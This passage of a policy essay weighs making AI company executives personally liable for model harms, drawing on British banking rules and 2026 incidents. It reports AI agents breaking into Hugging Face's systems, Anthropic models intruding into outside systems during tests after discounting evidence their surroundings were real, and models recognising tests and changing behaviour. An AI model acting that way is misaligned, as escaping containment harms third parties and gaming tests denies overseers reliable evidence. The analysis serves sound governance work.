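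The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, thinks existing law would be enough if prosecutors used it. He wants the people who manage AI companies to face prosecution and jail when their models get out of control, partly because he does not trust the current federal government to regulate AI. But the table above suggests that prosecutors would struggle unless an executive had lied. In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy published a model bill that combined a licensing agency with civil and criminal liability (thezvi, *RTFB*). None of these proposals would make a named executive responsible for a defined area and penalize them for failing to take reasonable steps there.

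The most developed criminal proposal leaves individuals out on purpose. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, responds to the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Had a person done it, prosecutors could have charged a series of crimes, but an AI system is not a legal person and has no guilty mind. Slabe's answer is an offence that only a company can commit. The prosecution would have to prove that:

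1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute.
2. The company developed and deployed the system, and internal use counts as deployment.

The company would avoid conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe borrows this structure from a British offence of failing to prevent fraud. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis instead proposes treating the AI system like an employee and its acts as the company's own. Slabe objects that a company's safeguards would then make no difference to its guilt.

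Parliament decided against making accused bank managers prove that they had taken care. That requirement seems easier to defend here, because the company holds the evidence and nobody goes to prison. Slabe does not oppose personal liability in general, having led the introduction of Australian workplace manslaughter laws that expose company officers to up to 25 years in prison.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed a model bill for US states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would make developers pay for any catastrophe their models cause, however careful they had been. A catastrophe includes 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage.

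The bill's wording may make some executives personally liable, although people usually describe it as company liability. Its definition of a developer includes any person who controls a developer through "day-to-day managerial authority" over developing or releasing models. It excludes passive investors and board members who lack that authority. The clause is probably meant for parent companies, but a court could read it to cover a chief executive who runs model development. That person would be liable for billions of dollars and could not argue in defense that they had taken reasonable steps, which is far harsher than anything in the SM&CR.

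### Do company penalties deter too little?

The case for making executives personally liable depends on four claims: penalties on companies deter too little, individuals respond to personal risk, the law can identify the right individual, and that individual has the power to act.

The claim about company penalties holds for current state law. SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies subject to its main duties, which all have revenue above $500 million. The claim also holds for the largest harms. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to avoid a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

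That argument supports penalties that do not depend on wealth, such as prison or a ban from the industry, and safety rules that apply before any harm occurs, which van der Merwe and colleagues prefer. It does not support suing executives for damages, because they have less money than their companies. Legislators could also raise the fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single breach that lasted a year could cost the developer $365 million.

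Slabe thinks convicting a company already harms its officers' careers and reputations. This is plausible for a famous chief executive, but less so for someone who cut a testing budget and moved to a rival before anything went wrong.

### Do individuals respond to personal risk?

Most senior managers in the PRA's survey said the British regime had changed their behaviour, and the threat of prison very likely has some effect too. A fine may have much less effect, because someone else often pays it. Delaware lets companies cover their officers' legal costs, and often the damages too, if the officers acted in good faith. Insurance covers much of the rest. In 2021, Boeing's directors agreed to a $237.5 million settlement of a shareholder lawsuit over their oversight of aircraft safety, and insurers paid it.

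Legislators can limit companies' ability to cover their executives' liability. The FCA forbids firms to pay, or insure against, the fines it imposes on their staff. The Future of Life Institute's bill would void contracts that shift a developer's liability to anyone else. This provision seems to be aimed at contracts that pass the cost to customers. Read literally, it might also void the developer's insurance, but it would still let the company cover its own chief executive's liability.

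People may also respond in unhelpful ways that depend on the legal test. If prosecutors must prove that an executive knew a statement was false, the executive is safer not knowing, and may prefer to hear bad test results in conversation or not at all. A reasonable-steps test removes that advantage, because a competent executive would have asked for the results. It also creates more paperwork, as British banks found, but this seems better than executives avoiding bad news, since investigators can at least read the paperwork after an accident.

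Personal liability could also put off good candidates. Most British firms told the PRA that senior posts had not become harder to fill, but far fewer people could run safety at a frontier AI company than could run compliance at a bank. Cautious people may be the first to refuse. Strict personal liability would make recruitment much harder, since no amount of care would protect executives from it.

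### Can the law identify the right person?

Two cases from computer security suggest that personal liability may fall on the executive with "security" in their job title. Hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers in 2016. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had the company pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign an agreement to keep quiet, while federal regulators were investigating an earlier breach. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing that investigation and concealing a crime. He got three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Prosecutors did not charge the person who was Uber's chief executive in 2016.

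Timothy Brown was in charge of security at SolarWinds, a company whose software Russian hackers used to reach its customers. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued him and the company for misleading investors about its security. A judge threw out most of the case in July 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025, so Brown paid no penalty after two years as a defendant.

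The jury convicted Sullivan for the cover-up, not for the breach itself, so he is a poor example of a scapegoat. Brown's case is more worrying for safety staff because the commission sued the person who described the company's security, but none of the executives who decided how much to spend on it. An AI company's head of safety, who signs reports about models that other people choose to build and release, would face the same risk.

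A statement of responsibilities could reduce this risk if the heads of research and product had to file one too. The company shouldn't have sole control over who is named, because it would have a strong incentive to name someone expendable. The Online Safety Act partly deals with this by requiring the named manager to play a significant role in running the relevant activities.

### Does that person have the power to act?

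An executive who can't stop a launch should not be punished for it, and *Park* allows a defence of powerlessness. But a company could exploit that defence by giving the title of safety officer to someone whom the chief executive can overrule or dismiss. The officer would then have a good defence, and the chief executive could say that safety was the officer's job.

Anthropic's policy does not specify what happens when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree, so the officer could be responsible for decisions without having the power to make them. The FRONTIER Act's audit of whether senior staff are "empowered" would at least reveal such an arrangement. A stronger rule would require anyone who overrules the safety officer to do so in writing and take over responsibility for the decision.

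## What reasonable steps would mean in AI development

A British regulator decides whether a senior manager took reasonable steps by asking what a competent person in the same post would have done at the time. No regulator can yet apply that test to an executive at a frontier AI company. The best guides to how it would work there are the regulators' criteria, a failed IT project at a bank and three incidents at AI companies in 2026.

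### What the FCA considers

The fullest version of the test is in the FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, a chapter of its manual on enforcement decisions and penalties. The chapter lists 18 considerations, which cover:

- the manager's role, how long they had held it, and the size and complexity of the firm
- whether they weighed the available information with reasonable care and reached a reasonable conclusion
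- whether they knew, or should have known, of regulators' concerns, and dealt promptly with suspected breaches
- whether they understood the business they ran, asked for explanations, took independent expert advice where appropriate, assessed the risks of expansion and watched the most profitable activities and people
- whether they delegated to suitable people, supervised them, kept reporting lines clear and had proper ways to review staff's competence
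- whether they examined the existing controls on taking the post, challenged the information they received, put adequate systems in place, and followed the law and the firm's own procedures
- whether they informed themselves before taking part in a collective decision
- whether they arranged orderly handovers, for themselves and for managers under them

The FCA also reads minutes, emails and organisation charts to find out what the manager was responsible for in practice, rather than relying only on the filed statement of responsibilities.

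Except for the "reasonable conclusion", which concerns the quality of the decision itself, these considerations are about how the manager did the job. Focusing on process helps a regulator that knows less about the technology than the manager does, but it causes problems when a careful process leads to a terrible decision.

### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its systems to a new platform over one weekend. Many customers could not use their accounts, all 550 branches were affected, and TSB took until December to fix all the problems. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *First SMCR enforcement decision for failure to take "reasonable steps"* (2023) describes the case as the first of its kind.

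According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca relied on a letter from SABIS, a technology company in TSB's corporate group that was building the platform with outside suppliers. Abarca was responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS. On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and one of the four critical suppliers had not yet confirmed that it was prepared. On 17 April Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers did not include the letter.

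The PRA objected that the letter was partly a forecast. Abarca knew that some tests were outstanding, but he did not ask for an updated confirmation before the migration or check whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' assurances. Smaller parts of the new system had already gone live and run into problems, so he should have had the bank formally reassess whether SABIS could cope.

Abarca had broken Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which covers whether a manager's area complies with regulation. The FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* notes that a regulator can use the conduct rules, the duty of responsibility or both. The PRA set the fine at 15% of his annual income, or £116,600, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the migration the year before.

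The PRA compared what the letter established with what Abarca told the board, and asked why he had not resolved the discrepancy. It did not have to show that it understood the platform better than he did. But because he settled, no tribunal tested this reasoning.

### When banks use AI

British regulators already face a milder version of the AI problem, because banks use AI to decide on loans, claims and complaints. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the FCA and PRA have refused to create a dedicated senior management post for AI. In practice, attention usually falls on the chief operations officer, who runs technology, and the chief risk officer. But every senior manager is also responsible for the AI tools in their own area, and is unlikely to avoid that responsibility by blaming the IT department.

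The House of Commons Treasury Committee heard that some managers struggle to assess opaque tools. On 20 January 2026 it asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on AI. It is not yet clear whether the FCA has met that deadline.

Addleshaw Goddard describes a case the guidance would have to resolve. A manager at a bank approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot. Advisers have warned that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly, from causes nobody can yet fix, and the bank has added imperfect safeguards. Customers now wait two days for a decision instead of a month. In 95% of cases the outcome is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The law firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the point arguable.

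Much would depend on whether the manager went on to have the tool's work checked. Failures in one case out of twenty should show up within days if anyone is checking, and the bank can then switch the tool off and compensate customers. A manager who had arranged those checks has a good defence, unlike one who first heard of the failures from a newspaper.

### When the company builds the model

People who build frontier models have no settled professional practice to follow. An auditor can point to auditing standards, but an AI company's safety officer mostly has the company's own policy, which may change several times a year. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

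Testing is less dependable too. An AI officer who insists on test results, rather than accepting promises as Abarca did, can still be misled, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Tests also become less informative as models improve. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best tests of whether its models can automate research have "saturated", meaning that the models do too well for the scores to show much. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

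Dangerous capabilities can also appear during training, before the company considers a launch. An officer who waits until the model is finished to check for them may act too late, so reasonable steps would have to include checks during training and a quick way to stop the training run.

OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to rivals, and says that its own pause in training hurt it competitively, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Competitive pressure is not among the FCA's 18 considerations, and a banker would probably fail if they argued that another bank would have mis-sold the same product. The argument is stronger for AI, because refusing to release a model may not reduce the danger much if a competitor releases a similar one the next month. But it applies only to the decision to go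 ahead, and does not excuse skipping a check that takes an afternoon.

These difficulties make it hard to judge whether an executive was right to think a model safe, but only a little harder to judge whether the executive read the results, passed on the doubts and checked that the test machines were offline.

### Safety cases as a record of steps taken

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 would produce much of the evidence a tribunal needs. Ideally the documents they call for before each run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, would amount to a safety case: a structured, evidence-based argument that the activity is safe enough to go ahead. A Chinese news article by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the process:

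1. The safety case covers how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how monitoring would catch a problem.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research. Each of them can veto the run.
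4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
5. If staff discover a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The senior leader in charge of the training run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance review. This fills a gap in OpenAI's earlier policies, which did not say who was responsible for starting a training run. The individual vetoes also make responsibility clearer, because a leader who could have stopped a run alone cannot easily blame the committee.

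The dissent report may be the most valuable part. At TSB, a colleague assigned to write one could have pointed out that the letter from SABIS was partly a forecast. Without a dissent report, a safety case written by people who want to proceed could also rely on forecasts that nobody challenges. The guidelines also require OpenAI to store records of what its AI agents did in a form nobody can alter, so an investigator would not have to rely on people's memories.

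OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and is reportedly still putting the guidelines into practice. No outsider can penalise a leader who signs a poor safety case. The process also needs people willing to dissent frankly in writing. Jasmine Wang, who co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme, was one of the three safety researchers the company dismissed in the autumn, according to the letter by Korbak and colleagues.

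### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR has published a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, but a case against an executive would depend on what people did before the break-in.

A tribunal would need to find out who was responsible for containing the agents, since OpenAI doesn't name anyone in its published policies. It would ask what that person knew about earlier escapes, whether anyone had independently tested the containment, and how long the company took to notice and stop the intrusion. It would also need testimony from the people who investigated the intrusion. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation and Mikita Balesni was also involved, but OpenAI has since dismissed both.

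A later lapse might make a stronger case. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. This lapse may have been much smaller than the July failure, but whoever was responsible for containment in September had that earlier failure as a warning. The pause would count in that person's favour.

### Anthropic's wrongly connected tests

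Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models access to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

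This is the easiest of the three cases for a reasonable-steps test, because checking whether a computer can reach the internet is ordinary engineering and doesn't require a theory of how models think. The models' reckless behaviour would be a weak defence, because tests are isolated in case a model does something unexpected.

The executive responsible probably never touched the configuration, so the case would depend on how they delegated and supervised the work. Relevant facts would include whether anyone had the job of confirming the isolation before each test, and whether an alarm would have gone off when a model reached an outside system. The order of events also matters, because four incidents that were discovered together could stem from one undetected mistake, while an incident that happened after staff knew about an earlier one would be much harder to excuse.

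### Anthropic's August risk report

The third case is about accuracy, and nobody was hurt. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but by less than a factor of two. The figure matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

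Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

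Anthropic's estimate looks defensible. METR estimated a speed-up of about 2 times for October, but its team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Well-informed people had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

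The public wording is harder to defend because, like Abarca's paragraph to the board, it left out a doubt stated in the underlying document. The people who approved it had also had a warning in May, when METR (2026) found that the same section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it neglected acceleration short of full automation. METR is not a regulator, but a competent officer would have taken particular care with that section the next time.

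A tribunal would first have to find that the wording broke a rule on accurate reporting. It would then need the drafts and an explanation from whoever left out the doubt. Protecting commercial secrets would be a poor reason for the omission, since admitting that the figure might exceed two reveals very little. The tribunal would also need the evidence behind the estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the figures properly.

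It is unclear who the Responsible Scaling Officer was when the report needed approval in August. Brinsa identifies the officer as Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan's predecessor, so the post may have changed hands again.

### A one per cent chance of catastrophe

Suppose Nadia, the safety officer at an AI company, follows every practice in the industry. She commissions all the usual tests, brings in outside experts, reads the dissent report and records her reasoning. She concludes that releasing the model carries a 1% chance of killing a million people. Every rival accepts similar odds, so she approves the release.

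Nadia does very well on most of the FCA's considerations because she understood the model, took advice and hid nothing. In conduct-rule cases, the FCA treats a manager as blameless if they assessed the information with due care, reached a reasonable conclusion and acted on it. Whether Nadia is blameless therefore depends on whether her conclusion was reasonable.

It does not look reasonable to judge Nadia's decision only against what rivals do. A 1% chance of a million deaths amounts, on average, to 10,000 deaths, and hardly anyone would let a company accept that for a commercial product. If companies make twenty such releases and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The bank's tool failed more often, but the bank, unlike Nadia's company, could notice the failures, stop and pay compensation.

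Even so, a tribunal might have to clear her. If no rule limits the risk a company may take, the company hasn't broken one, and the duty of responsibility does not apply. If the law did set a limit, say one in a million, her own note would be nearly conclusive evidence against her. The standard can show whether she was careful, but someone else has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

A colleague who wrote "low" where Nadia wrote "1%" would also be harder to prosecute, so officers would learn to avoid numbers. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a numerical estimate, however rough, and treating a missing one as a failure.

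### Hindsight, late punishment and low standards

After an accident, people can easily pick out the one warning that mattered from fifty others. Regulators can reduce this hindsight bias by judging the record as it stood when the manager acted, and the FCA's test refers to what a competent manager would have done "at that time". In the August case, a tribunal should give little weight to Anthropic's amended securities filing of 10 November, in which the company stated that it had met the threshold on the basis of what it expected from future models. Dated documents help, but they will not remove the bias completely, because the people reading them know what happened later.

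Punishment may also come too late. The PRA fined Abarca five years after the migration, and after a catastrophe a fine would hardly matter. The threat of punishment might still deter people, but a regulator would do better to act on near misses and broken procedures. There are many of these. In its August report, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous use. But the law would first have to require safety procedures, so that a lapse counts as a breach even when nobody is hurt.

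If a regulator acted on near misses, companies could start hiding them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was glad that Anthropic had revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose. Anthropic might not do so again if each admission led to a fine. The FCA already considers how quickly and completely a person reported a breach. An AI regulator could go further by promising leniency for prompt reports and keeping its heaviest penalties for concealment.

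The most serious objection concerns industry custom. David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, thinks AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). If he is right, an officer who matches the rest of the industry is still careless. The FCA compares managers with a competent manager, not an average one, but a tribunal with no other standard would probably come to judge officers by industry practice.

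Regulators can set minimum steps against which to judge officers. Judging by the incidents of 2026, modest ones could include an independent check that test systems are offline, a written dissent before major training runs, and public reports that state the same doubts as the private versions. The FCA will not act against someone whose behaviour it considers in line with its guidance at the time. Under a similar rule, written steps would protect careful officers as well as catch careless ones. But AI changes fast, and officers could defend themselves by pointing to steps that no longer work. The regulator would have to revise the steps often and make clear that they do not protect an officer who knows they have stopped working.
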